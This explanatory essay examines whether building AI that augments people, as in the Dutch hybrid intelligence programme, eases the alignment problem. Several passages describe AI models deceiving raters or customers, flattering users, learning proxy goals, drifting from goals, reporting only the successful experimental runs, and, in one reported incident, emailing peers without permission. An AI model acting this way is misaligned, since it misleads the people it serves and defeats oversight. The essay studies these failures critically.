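# Does Building AI to Assist People Rather Than Replace Them Change the Alignment Problem?

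## What is the alignment problem, and how could a research goal change it?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue, and keep pursuing, what its developers, users or society intend. Much alignment research takes a system's purpose as given and is about how to make a system with that purpose safe. In *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020) instead proposed a purpose for the field. They wanted it to build "hybrid intelligence", a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people instead of replacing them and reaches goals neither could reach alone. A large research programme now pursues that aim, while other developers want systems that do whole jobs without people. Whether the choice of aim makes alignment easier depends on what goes wrong when a system is misaligned.

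Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to clear her inbox before a holiday. She wants it to answer urgent messages and file the rest. Deleting everything would follow her instruction literally but defeat its purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These parties can disagree; the woman's employer, for example, may want every message kept.

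*Misalignment* can mean that a system departs from a specified target, or that its behaviour turns out to harm someone. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues for keeping these senses apart and fixing the target in advance, since otherwise people can reconstruct the "intention" afterwards from whatever happened. On that view, emptying the inbox is a failure of alignment even if the inbox held nothing important.

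Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish mistakes from misalignment in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that burns out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. They reserve "misalignment" for harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, such as giving confident answers that pass human scrutiny even though the system has information that they are wrong. They define "knowingly" very broadly, including biases a model learned in training, so the line between mistakes and misalignment is less sharp than these examples suggest.

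### How developers make current models

A general-purpose model begins as a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model and adjust the weights to reduce its errors, which for a language model are mostly errors in predicting the next fragment of text. This gives the model broad knowledge, and post-training then prepares it for a particular job, largely through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs that receive scores, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. According to Bengio and colleagues, the scores come mainly from people who rate the outputs or from programs that check them against a criterion, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers then add software that gives the model memory,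 a browser or an email account, so that it can work as an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight.

Developers train a model on a score that stands in for the intended goal, rather than writing the goal into the weights, and the score may be a poor substitute. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes how, even when the score is perfectly specified, a model can learn a proxy, something that merely coincided with high scores during training. If the inbox assistant trained only on cases where a low unread count and a well-kept inbox coincided, it could have learned to produce either one.

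Deception, weak oversight and goal drift all stem partly from this process. Human raters reward what they believe is good, so a model can earn reward by misleading them. Oversight is weak because raters' ability to judge is limited, and goals can drift because the model's goal is a learned tendency that may change.

### Deception, oversight and drift

An AI system deceives people when it causes them to hold false beliefs because those beliefs help it achieve what its training rewarded. For example, a customer-service chatbot trained on satisfaction ratings might tell customers that their refund is on its way, whether or not it is, because customers who hear this give five stars.

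The "because" in that definition is hard to establish. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that flips two coins, one to decide whether it trades on inside information and one to decide whether it admits to doing so. A quarter of the time it will trade and conceal the fact. It looks like a liar, yet nothing in the machine selected the false report for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov proposes comparing a model's preference for denying a real trade, which protects the gains, with its preference for admitting to a trade that never happened, which gains nothing. If the model favours the beneficial falsehood over the other, that is evidence that the benefit of misleading someone shapes its answers. Experiments on two families of openly downloadable models found both deceptive-looking behaviour without the mechanism and cases where what the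 recipient knew causally affected the model's preference for a false answer. For the refund chatbot, the equivalent check is whether it misreports refunds just as often when the false answer would lose it stars.

Deception does not require a false statement. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. It also discusses sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter users at the expense of useful correction. Sycophancy is close to deception, though a system shaped by human approval may tell people what they like to hear without any further objective.

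Scalable oversight is the set of methods for judging AI output correctly even when the AI is more capable than the person judging. A shopkeeper who reads no Japanese cannot tell whether a machine translation of her contract into Japanese is right. If she orders ten thousand pages in her own language, she could judge any page but will never get through them all. The two standard definitions, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents together, each address one of these problems. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote about making good use of limited human oversight, and in 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues wrote about supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. Agents raise both problems at once, since they can act faster than a person reviews and outside the reviewer's expertise, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI*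 (2026) notes. Shah and colleagues expect oversight to become harder as the gap in capability widens, and for sufficiently powerful systems they plan to use AI to help with the judging.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, says that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations, and that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system of oversight. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Labs do not publish everything, so this is only weak evidence that none of them do. Still, developers appear to be handing oversight to AI before anyone has shown that this works.

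Goal drift is a gradual departure from the goal a system was given, over a long task or through continued learning. For example, a family tells a meal-planning assistant to keep salt low. For two months they ask for more flavour and praise the dishes that have it, and the plans grow saltier, although nobody withdrew the instruction. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured drift in agents during use, without further training. They gave each agent a goal and then exposed it to competing ones, or had it first pursue another goal as a means to an end, over stretches of more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure. This seems to be partly because agents become more prone to matching patterns in the preceding text as that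 text grows longer.

A separate worry, especially for hybrid intelligence, is that a system's goals could drift as it continues to learn. Akata and colleagues want systems that learn from the people around them during operation, and they acknowledge an "inherent tension" between that adaptivity and safety. DeepMind's approach offers little help with this problem because Shah and colleagues explicitly leave goal drift to future work.

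### Three routes from a research goal to a safer system

A research goal is a statement about what some people hope to build. It can affect alignment only by changing what those people do, which could happen in three obvious ways.

A research goal can change what developers reward. Developers who want a capable replacement for a worker will tend to score finished work. Those who want a collaborator can score how well the system serves the person it works with, even when it must infer that person's wishes, as in formal models called assistance games. A reward that depends on a person usually depends on what that person believes, so this apparent gain for alignment is not assured, as the refund chatbot shows. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* names appropriate reliance as the proper design objective. Appropriate reliance means that people accept the system's help when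 it deserves acceptance, and a satisfaction rating does not measure that.

The goal can also change autonomy, meaning how much the system does without a person. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and judged autonomy to be one of the most prominent reasons researchers give for worrying about alignment. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another and their interests or information may differ. If people delegate less, a difference in aims can do less damage. How much less depends on how well the person who stays involved can tell good work from bad.

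Lastly, a research goal can change which capabilities researchers build. Vamplew and colleagues, quoted by McKinlay and colleagues, name three things that make aligned behaviour harder to ensure and misaligned behaviour more damaging: greater intellectual capacity, a broader set of available actions, and a wider domain of use. A programme that never builds long-running autonomous agents avoids some of that, but it may build other risky capabilities. Akata and colleagues call for machines with a theory of mind, a working model of what other people believe and want, because teamwork needs one, but the same ability also helps a machine deceive people. Researchers also disagree about which capabilities are safe. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, observe that reducing a model's factual errors looks like progress to researchers who equate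 alignment with reliable performance, while those who fear an AI takeover may object because the same work makes a potentially hostile system more competent.

An organisation can use these routes only if it controls the relevant stage of development. Different organisations often handle different stages, so a team may well build a collaborator on a model that another company trained for autonomous work. That team can decide how much the system does alone, but it has far less control over what the original training rewarded or which capabilities it produced.

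Each of the following questions concerns one or more of these routes. Two are mainly about reward: whether a reward for helping produces the right goals, and whether a collaborator has less reason to deceive. Two are about autonomy: whether people can oversee AI that is better than they are, and whether assistance turns into delegation. Goal drift in a system that keeps adapting to its users involves both reward and autonomy. Capability matters wherever human-AI teams must compete with AI working alone, because developers have little reason to keep building for a team that adds nothing.

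### One laboratory assistant, described twice

Akata and colleagues illustrate their agenda with a scientist in a commercial pharmaceutical laboratory. She is investigating a compound that might inhibit neurodegeneration, and the amount of data available online overwhelms her. Her virtual assistant searches dozens of databases, scans the recent literature, emails scientists who wrote relevant papers, except those at competing companies, and consults the corresponding system at a sister laboratory in China. She and the assistant analyse the findings together and conclude that others have already tested the compound and that it did not show the required activity. The work takes a day instead of weeks.

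In this version the scientist chooses the question, takes part in the analysis and owns the conclusion. Things can still go wrong, mostly in the material she receives. If training rewarded the assistant for satisfying its users, it might emphasize encouraging studies and leave the failed trial until the last page, even though every item was accurate. She has the expertise to spot a bad study but no time to repeat a search through dozens of databases, which is why she asked for help. If she keeps showing enthusiasm for the compound over a long exchange, the task could also shift from finding out whether it works to finding support for it.

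If the same assistant runs the whole project, it selects the compound, searches, writes to authors, commissions the experiments, interprets them and delivers a report. This is now realistic. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) discusses tools that can perform research independently, and argues that scientists who use them must oversee them carefully, disclose what the tools contributed and answer for the results. The scientist sees only the end of a long series of steps. A misread paper in the first week can shape every later experiment. The system could run an experiment twenty times and report only the two runs that worked, or reduce a goal such as slowing neurodegeneration to changing one laboratory measurement. In one respect, this system may be safer than the assistant, because its developers can score it against experimental results,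 which it can't improve by flattering a hopeful scientist.

The contrast is only partial, because even the collaborator acts unsupervised when it sends the emails. Bengio and colleagues describe a human in the loop as someone who reviews and approves actions before a system executes them. In the scenario, nobody approves the emails or can recall them. Anyone who receives a question about a compound learns what the laboratory is working on, and an author with a university address may consult for a competitor. The exchange with the sister laboratory's system may involve no person at either end.

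Such incidents have since occurred. Huxiu, a Chinese technology outlet, recounts in *AI混进学术圈，人类第一反应是“叫家长”* (2026) how one researcher's ChatGPT used the researcher's mailbox to ask peers for data without permission. It also cites a test called CI-Work, in which models leaked sensitive information at rates between 15.8% and 50.9%. These figures are second-hand and are weak evidence about any particular laboratory, but even the lower rate would alarm a pharmaceutical company.

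Requiring the scientist to approve each email would restore the check but take up some of the time the assistant saves. Researchers do not agree on where such checks belong. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* reports on interviews that Ai2, an AI model developer, held with 17 US scientists. They wanted to check how agents carry out research and to help set the limits, but no single boundary for acceptable use emerged across scientific tasks.

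## What does the hybrid intelligence programme assume, and what has it built?

The idea of a computer as a scientist's partner is almost as old as AI research. In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He had recorded how he used his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went to preparation, such as hunting for data and plotting graphs. He proposed that people set the goals, formulate the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while computers do the routine work in between. Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He treated a person, her language, her tools and her training as a single system, and wanted to improve them together so that people could solve harder problems. His laboratory later invented the computer mouse.

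Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of its work, and that the period of symbiosis before then might last ten years or five hundred. Frank van Harmelen, the computer scientist at VU Amsterdam who leads the hybrid intelligence programme, has been more confident that people will stay necessary. In a 2023 interview, Ammodo's *Frank van Harmelen on how humans and machines can work together successfully*, he said the idea that machine intelligence will eventually equal human intelligence is outdated. Much of the programme's case depends on whether machines will continue to need people.

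### A Dutch grant and a European conference

In August 2019 the Dutch Research Council (NWO) awarded a ten-year grant to a consortium of six universities: VU Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. The project's title, *Hybrid Intelligence: augmenting human intellect*, echoes Engelbart's. The grant came from Gravitation, a scheme for long-term fundamental research financed by the Dutch education ministry. According to TU Delft's *EEMCS active in three new Gravitation programmes* (2019), the council awarded six programmes about €113 million in total in that round.

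The hybrid intelligence grant was €19.0 million, according to the University of Groningen (2019), and Universiteit Leiden's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* (2019) gives the same figure. Van Harmelen and others round it to €20 million. A second Groningen announcement, *Gravitation Grant for designing Hybrid Intelligence* (2019), gives "nearly EUR 20 million".

The grant runs until 2029. The University of Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021, according to its *Hybrid Intelligence*. Slides from a talk by van Harmelen at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, list 50 faculty members and three cohorts of doctoral students and postdocs, totalling 75 people, 25 of whom the centre had yet to hire. The programme is large for a university field but far smaller than any frontier AI company.

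The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a national institution, and is European mainly through its conference series and partners such as HumanE-AI-Net, an EU-funded network of research centres. The centre organised the first conference on Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI) in Amsterdam, and later editions were held in Munich, Malmö and Pisa. Lenaerts (2026), in *Call for contributions for the 5th International Conference on Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence*, announced the fifth for Brussels on 6–10 July 2026 and invited philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. Van Harmelen sees the programme as part of a European approach. In VU Amsterdam's *Frank van Harmelen in the Knowledge Graph Insights podcast* (2025), he contrasts Europe's concern for responsible behaviour with an American debate dominated by big technology companies and a Chinese one dominated by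 central government.

### The premises of the 2020 agenda

The programme's founding paper is a 2020 research agenda by Akata and colleagues. Its argument for augmenting people rests on four premises about machines, people and teams. The premises can be assessed separately, and some have held up better than others.

The hybrid intelligence programme assumes that machines lack abilities that people have. Akata and colleagues granted that AI already surpassed people at many tasks in pattern recognition, machine learning, reasoning and optimisation, but wrote that it fell short on general world knowledge, common sense, collaboration, adaptability, responsible behaviour and explanation. They called AI systems "idiots savants", expert in a very narrow range and useless outside it.

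They also held that people and machines have complementary skills. People handle probabilities badly, think short-term, favour their own group and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. A machine could compensate for these weaknesses while people supplied what it lacked. In *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence*, Van Harmelen gives a reason for this view that does not depend on current weaknesses. He expects human and artificial intelligence to differ as much as a bird's flight differs from an aeroplane's, so replacing one with the other makes little scientific sense.

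The analogy supports the claim that human and machine intelligence are different, but not that they do better together, since planes fly without help from birds. Experiments on human-AI teams are needed to show that the person still contributes something the machine needs.

The programme's publications are also inconsistent about what machines contribute. VU Amsterdam's *Gravitation project* describes computers as "unaffected by bias". Akata and colleagues warned against replacing human biases with those of machines, and van Harmelen told Ammodo that discriminatory training data can reinforce stereotypes. The warning is right, and it matters for the division of labour between people and machines, because a machine that shares its users' prejudices can't correct them.

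The programme also assumes that keeping people in the loop prevents misuse. In 2020, Akata and colleagues feared that users would overestimate a system's range of expertise and deploy it on tasks where it was incompetent, possibly with catastrophic results. They proposed keeping human experts involved. This works if the experts can see where the system's competence ends. They can with a program that only detects lung tumours, because nobody will ask it about a broken wrist. A general language model will answer questions about both, in the same confident tone whether or not the answer is any good. Van Harmelen noticed this difficulty in 2023, when he described ChatGPT as built always to provide an answer. With general models, experts therefore have the harder job of judging each answer, rather than mainly keeping a narrow tool to its intended tasks.

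Lastly, the programme assumes that people and machines can share goals. Van Harmelen writes that meaningful collaboration "assumes a shared set of values and goals", while VU Amsterdam describes interaction in which people and artificial agents "negotiate and align goals". If shared goals are a precondition of teamwork, as in the first version, then hybrid intelligence needs a solution to the alignment problem before it can start. If they are a result of teamwork, as in the second, then collaboration might itself be part of a solution, but someone has to explain how. Two colleagues who negotiate a goal can usually assume that the other means what she says. A developer who trained a model on a score cannot assume this about the model, for the reasons given in the previous section.

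### Four research challenges

Akata and colleagues derived four research challenges from the list of missing abilities, which the programme abbreviates as CARE: collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable AI.

Under *collaborative* AI, they ask how to design a computational theory of mind that can plan collaboration between people and artificial agents. They want such models to be recursive, meaning that they can represent beliefs about other beliefs. For example, a person in a corridor may avoid a collision by thinking "she thinks that I plan to go right". Researchers at Groningen and Leiden have tested the idea in games. According to van Harmelen, in podcast excerpts that VU Amsterdam published, computers with a theory of mind did better than those without one at both competing and collaborating. The result supports using theory of mind for teamwork, but it also means that the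 ability can help a system compete against the other player.

The *adaptive* challenge arises because teams, tasks and preferences change. One question is how a learning system can accommodate such changes without relearning everything each time. To keep this learning safe, Akata and colleagues suggested placing a constraint in the reward, in explicit symbolic rules, or in the process by which the system tries out new behaviour. They also wanted the system to record changes in its data, settings and concepts, so that people could trace why it made a particular decision at a particular time. This record would help someone find out when a goal began to drift, though it would not prevent the drift.

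For *responsible* AI, they ask how best to verify an agent's architecture and behaviour to prove its ethical "scope". They separate the ethics of the people who build a system from ethical reasoning by the system itself. In one approach to the latter, users tell the system their norms while it is running, because the right way to support a person depends heavily on the situation. This challenge is the closest of the four to alignment. Van Harmelen, the programme's director, said in 2025 that it had perhaps been the hardest, and that making a team's shared norms of behaviour computationally concrete had proved "quite elusive". His assessment counts against simply assuming that a team has shared goals.

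*Explainable* AI includes the question of how to evaluate the quality and strength of an explanation. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another and are content with one or two causes, so a useful explanation leaves out most of the causal history. Akata and colleagues noted that many earlier studies had examined how users interact with explanations but not whether the explanations faithfully described the algorithm's decision. They also ask how explanations can improve users' trust. Trust is a risky target on its own, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer improves it too.

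### A diabetes assistant that follows rules

The programme's best-documented system supports people with type 2 diabetes, who often don't follow advice about diet and exercise. *Viewpoint* (Dudzik, van der Waa and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers of existing products start from the technology and pay too little attention to how much patients must collaborate with professionals and other caretakers. Chen, Baez Santamaria and colleagues demonstrated a dialogue system along these lines at HHAI 2024 (*Intelligent Support Systems for Lifestyle Change*). *Collaborative hybrid intelligence platform CHIP* (Den Hengst, Alaka and Kamphorst, 2026) describes the software, which other researchers can now download and modify.

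CHIP has six modules. Suppose a patient named Anna types that she likes cycling. A *knowledge extractor* turns her sentence into a triple of subject, predicate and object: "Anna – likes – cycling". A *knowledge store* adds the triple to a graph of facts about Anna and also holds a graph of general knowledge about diabetes. A *reasoner* then queries both graphs and applies rules to determine whether to ask Anna another question or give her advice. A *response generator* puts the result into a sentence, which Anna reads in the *user interface*, a chat window. The *logger* keeps a record for the researchers.

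In the default version, the extractor uses predefined rules and language-processing techniques, the reasoner uses rules and the response generator uses templates. This affects alignment in a way that den Hengst and colleagues do not discuss. The default reasoner and response generator are not trained to please Anna, so they lack the tendency to flatter that training on satisfaction ratings can give a chatbot. A researcher who dislikes a piece of advice can also look up the facts and the rule behind it. Both advantages come from the use of rules and templates rather than from the collaborative purpose, and researchers can lose them by changing a module. CHIP already offers large language models as alternative response generators, and den Hengst and colleagues envisage using reinforcement learning to update the system's record of a patient's preferences.

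They also describe how such a system might test a guess about Anna. If data on weather and movement suggested that she avoids cycling in heavy rain, the chatbot could remark that it was pouring, say it wouldn't want to be out in it, and ask whether she would. They call this testing the hypothesis "subtly". It does little harm when the subject is cycling, but the chatbot would be pretending to make small talk to extract information, and pretending to dislike rain it can't feel. Asking Anna directly might fit better with the programme's commitment to explainable AI.

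Master's students at Delft have also used CHIP to study deception by patients. They looked at how to detect patients who misreport their diet or exercise, and one student compared empathetic with affirming responses to the causes of misreporting. So the team's goals are not entirely shared even here, where the patient and her assistant are both supposedly working towards her health. The professionals may disagree too. In one of den Hengst and colleagues' examples, a dietitian recommends smaller portions, a general practitioner wants less refined sugar, and the people who care for the patient every day think neither will work until she has a routine. Whose advice should prevail is still an open problem, which researchers can use CHIP to study.

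CHIP has not got very far as a test of hybrid intelligence. The published code is version 0.0.1. The chat is for patients, and direct conversation with clinicians, caretakers and relatives is a future possibility, although CHIP was built to include them. Den Hengst and colleagues report uses in prototypes, student projects and studies of dialogue, but no trial showing that patients did better with CHIP than without it.

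### Cameras, robots and a model of a good team

The programme's work on surgery is at an earlier stage, or at least has a thinner public record. Surgeons use digital cameras during delicate operations such as the repair of small nerves. Van Harmelen told Ammodo in 2023 that these cameras could already obey spoken commands, such as to turn ten degrees to the right. He hoped that the camera would eventually become a full member of the surgical team and zoom in at the right moment without being told. It cannot yet anticipate what the surgeon wants, which is the ability that would make it a collaborator rather than a tool. VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?* names microsurgeons at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam as the partners. Neither account gives an error rate, an operating time or a comparison with a human assistant.

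There is a little more data on robots for children. Akata and colleagues cite work by Mike Ligthart and others on how a robot and a child get acquainted, which matters for robots that accompany children through long hospital stays. The researchers identified five patterns of interaction, including open and closed questions and turn-taking planned in advance, and evaluated them with 75 children aged 8 to 11. Some of the robot's behaviours worked substantially better than others. These findings are useful for designing conversations, but they provide little evidence about whether a child and a robot together achieve what neither could alone.

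Projects this varied are hard to compare without a standard for what makes a good human-AI team. In *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams*, Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2026) tried to supply one. They started with the Team Diagnostic Survey, an established questionnaire for human teams, and asked hybrid intelligence researchers which of its 22 properties also mattered when some members were machines. They described four example teams: people and robots in a warehouse, a viewer and a film recommender, a researcher and an AI assistant, and a shepherd with dogs. The last team contains no AI, but the programme had used the comparison before. In Leiden-Delft-Erasmus' *Hybrid intelligence and the computer as a sheepdog for humans*, Catholijn Jonker of TU Delft, one of the grant's applicants, likens hybrid intelligence to a dog that makes a shepherd better at herding sheep.

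Fifty researchers attended the opening session in May 2023 and then discussed the properties in groups for about two and a half hours. Only 15 completed the survey, which was split into three questionnaires, so five people judged each property. The reported finding that all participants considered 12 of the 22 properties important therefore refers to five people per property. At least three of five endorsed each of the other 10. Dell'Anna and colleagues used the answers and earlier literature to build a model with seven main attributes, divided into 16 more specific ones.

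| Attribute | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Boundedness | Members know who is on the team and in what role, and can identify each other |
| Interdependence | Members rely on each other and on ways to communicate and coordinate |
| Competency | The pooled skills cover the task, and members know each other's strengths and weaknesses |
| Purposefulness | The purpose matters to the people involved, and members share knowledge of the objectives |
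| Initiative | The team's structure lets members act independently and without prompting |
| Normativity | Members know the team's norms and adjust their behaviour to them |
| Effectiveness | Users are satisfied, the team improves over time, and members learn and grow |

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested whether other people could use the model by running competitions at two international conferences and a meeting of the Dutch consortium, and collected 48 scenarios that participants had written with it. Participants treated transparent objectives as a natural part of teamwork. They considered autonomy important mainly for the AI members, presumably because everyone takes it for granted in people. The exercise supports the claim that designers find the attributes relevant, but it doesn't show whether teams that score well on them make fewer mistakes, because nobody measured a working team's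 results.

One participant objected that "non-humans lack intrinsic motivation toward team success", denying that an AI member shares the team's goal in the way a person does. Others wondered whether updating an algorithm counts as changing the team's membership, since the interactions may change dramatically afterwards. That suggestion deserves attention from anyone worried about goal drift, because a software company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight without telling the people who work with it.

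In 2023, another participant observed that the people in all three human-AI teams could do their jobs without the AI, but the AI could do no work on its own. The participants thought the shepherd and the dogs depended on each other far more.

### The 2020 list in 2026

Most of the machine weaknesses that Akata and colleagues listed no longer hold as described. A current language model has broad general knowledge and enough common sense for ordinary conversation and much office work. Its expertise isn't limited to one narrow range, since the same model can write software, translate a contract and discuss a diagnosis. Its abilities are uneven, and a user can't infer its gaps from a description of what it was built to do.

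The remaining items have changed form. Models explain themselves readily and in good prose, but an explanation can satisfy a user without describing how the system reached its answer, a problem Akata and colleagues had already identified. Models adapt easily within a conversation, but they less often change lastingly from experience, because developers usually fix a model's weights before release. Agents take instructions, ask questions and divide up work, so they can collaborate in a practical sense. It is still unclear whether they can be trusted to follow a team's norms when nobody checks, which was always the most important item for alignment.

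Van Harmelen's later account of AI in science went out of date even faster. In an undated VU Amsterdam article from about the middle of the grant, he said that AI already performed quite well at reviewing literature and analysing data, and had made great strides in helping with writing. He thought it could not yet come up with hypotheses or devise experiments, though he allowed that this might change. The same article mentions a Google program that collaborates with scientists. This is apparently the AI co-scientist, which Google had introduced in February 2025 as a system for generating hypotheses and research proposals. In late 2026, AI systems both come up with hypotheses and devise experiments. The research agents that Pennock discusses, mentioned in the previous section, can carry out research independently, including these two steps.

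Forming hypotheses was one of the tasks that Licklider reserved for people in 1960. People can keep the others, setting goals and evaluating results, for as long as they choose, but that choice protects their role less securely than software's inability to do the work. A pharmaceutical company that kept its scientist because the software could not design an experiment now needs another reason to keep her. It may have one if she catches errors or has knowledge the software lacks. The argument for hybrid intelligence therefore depends much more than it did in 2020 on tests of whether people and AI still do better together, which a later section covers.

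Progress in AI does not weaken the programme's moral premise. Van Harmelen also called replacing people "socially unattractive", and someone who wants to keep meaningful work for scientists can hold that view however good the machines become. But on that view, augmentation is a preference that may require giving something up, and the programme can no longer present it simply as better engineering.

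The programme's ambitions add to the difficulty. VU Amsterdam's account of the Gravitation project describes "A.I.nstein", a computer co-author that would contribute to every step of a scientific publication. If a system can contribute to every step, someone can probably connect the steps and leave out the human author. Whether the system is a collaborator or a replacement would then depend on how people deploy it, since its capabilities would be much the same in either case.

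### Is "human-centred" a useful distinction?

A more basic objection is that good intentions toward people do not distinguish helpful systems from harmful ones. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, raises it against "human-centred AI", usually defined as AI meant to enhance human abilities instead of replacing them. Ryan (2024), in *We're only human after all*, counted at least 27 universities with centres that promote this approach, and it has shaped the EU's AI Act. Van Harmelen treats such centres as working on hybrid intelligence under another name, so the objection applies to his programme too.

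Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, argues that all AI is human-centred, because AI is a relationship in which an artefact appears to perform some human cognitive labour. An abacus qualifies, and so does an alarm clock, which took over from the "knocker-uppers" who once woke British workers by tapping or shooting peas at their windows. If every case is human-centred, the label excludes nothing. Guest proposes to ask instead what the relationship does to people, and sorts the answers into three types. *Enhancement* is beneficial and typically teaches new skills, as the abacus does. *Replacement* is neutral and leaves skills as they were. *Displacement* is harmful, because people lose skills and the labour behind the machine disappears from view. (The programme uses "replacement" for what it wants to avoid, so the two vocabularies clash.)

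The designer's purpose cannot settle whether a tool is a neutral replacement or displacement, because the same tool can be either, depending on who uses it. A calculator is a neutral replacement for an adult who can already add, but it is displacement for a child who uses it before learning to add and so never acquires the skill. Guest classes image generators, companion chatbots and large language models used for essay writing as displacement throughout. In the version published in 2026, Guest demands that the field recognise displacement and act when it occurs.

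The general point is convincing, but the verdict on language models is too quick. If the effect of a calculator depends on who uses it and when, the effect of a language model should too. A student who has it write her essay is using it differently from an experienced historian who has it criticise a finished draft. Guest's evidence includes a study of high-school mathematics by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. The words "without guardrails" suggest that design makes a difference, which is what the programme's researchers would say.

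The programme's standards are a better reply to criticism than its slogan is. The 2020 definition requires a combined system to reach goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone, and many products sold as human-centred would fail that test. Dell'Anna and colleagues also count team members' learning, growth and satisfaction as part of a team's effectiveness. By their standard, an assistant that made its user less competent would be a defective team member even if the work got done, which is close to what Guest asks for. However, some of their participants rated opportunities to grow among the less important measures, and the standard can protect users only if someone applies it.

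The two criteria can also conflict. The scientist in the pharmaceutical laboratory gets her answer in a day instead of weeks, and may well reach conclusions that neither she nor her assistant could have reached alone. If after five years she can no longer search the literature or recognise a bad study without help, the team still meets the 2020 definition but fails the 2026 standard. She can also no longer do her job of noticing when the machine is wrong.

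## How far is frontier AI development aimed at replacing people?

The hybrid intelligence programme is defined in contrast to AI that replaces people. The research plans of the companies with the most capable models are partly aimed at building such AI. Their products are less clearly aimed at replacement, because people use the same models both to get help with their work and to hand it over. Whether a company seems to be replacing people or assisting them can depend on whether one looks at its aims, how it trains a model or how customers use it.

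### What the companies say they want

OpenAI stated its aim in its 2018 Charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition makes the ability to replace people the measure of success. Software that made every accountant twice as productive but could do nothing without one would not count as AGI. But the definition doesn't require anyone to lose a job, since a system that outperforms accountants could still work alongside them.

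Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new principles in April 2026. *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) counts two mentions of AGI in them, compared with 12 in OpenAI's Charter, but concludes that only the language has changed. The plan Altman and Pachocki published in June, *Built for broad benefit* (2026), supports that reading. The first of its three main goals for OpenAI is to build an automated AI researcher, a system that can increasingly automate research while staying steerable and accountable. Altman and Pachocki think that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They want this partly because alignment is a hard research problem, and they expect to need AI to make enough progress on it.

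In the same plan, Altman and Pachocki write, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," a view similar to van Harmelen's. They call that future unfulfilling and dangerous, and expect people to keep deciding what is worth doing. This role is smaller than the one Licklider gave people, and closer to a client's than a colleague's. The scientist in the pharmaceutical laboratory would still have this role if she chose the disease, left everything else to the system and read the report at the end.

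The plan also commits OpenAI more firmly to the automated researcher than to its promise about human judgement. It gives a rough date for the researcher, but no date for the promise and no test an outsider could use to tell whether OpenAI had kept it.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or only expects one. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. The threshold is a warning line, not a goal, so Anthropic was not announcing that it wants to do without researchers. But it expects its models to speed up AI research this much and continues to develop them, so it has accepted that speed-up.

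METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks the warning may have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Researchers can also pursue replacement without stating it as a goal, through the tests they choose. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that machine learning researchers usually call a problem solved when a system working alone beats a human baseline. Such tests reward confident answers but seldom reward asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping the user learn, so developers have less reason to improve those abilities. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring what a person and an AI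 achieve together, what the person learns, how much control the person keeps and how well the two recover from misunderstandings.

They concede that recruiting people is slow and expensive, so they would test models alone for basic screening, use simulated users while a design is still changing, and bring in real participants before deployment. They also note that the field already tests people and models together when it is worried about harm, as in evaluations of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. It is less clear how much the choice of benchmarks steers development, because companies would have commercial reasons to automate work even if every benchmark measured people and models together.

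### How much can AI do alone?

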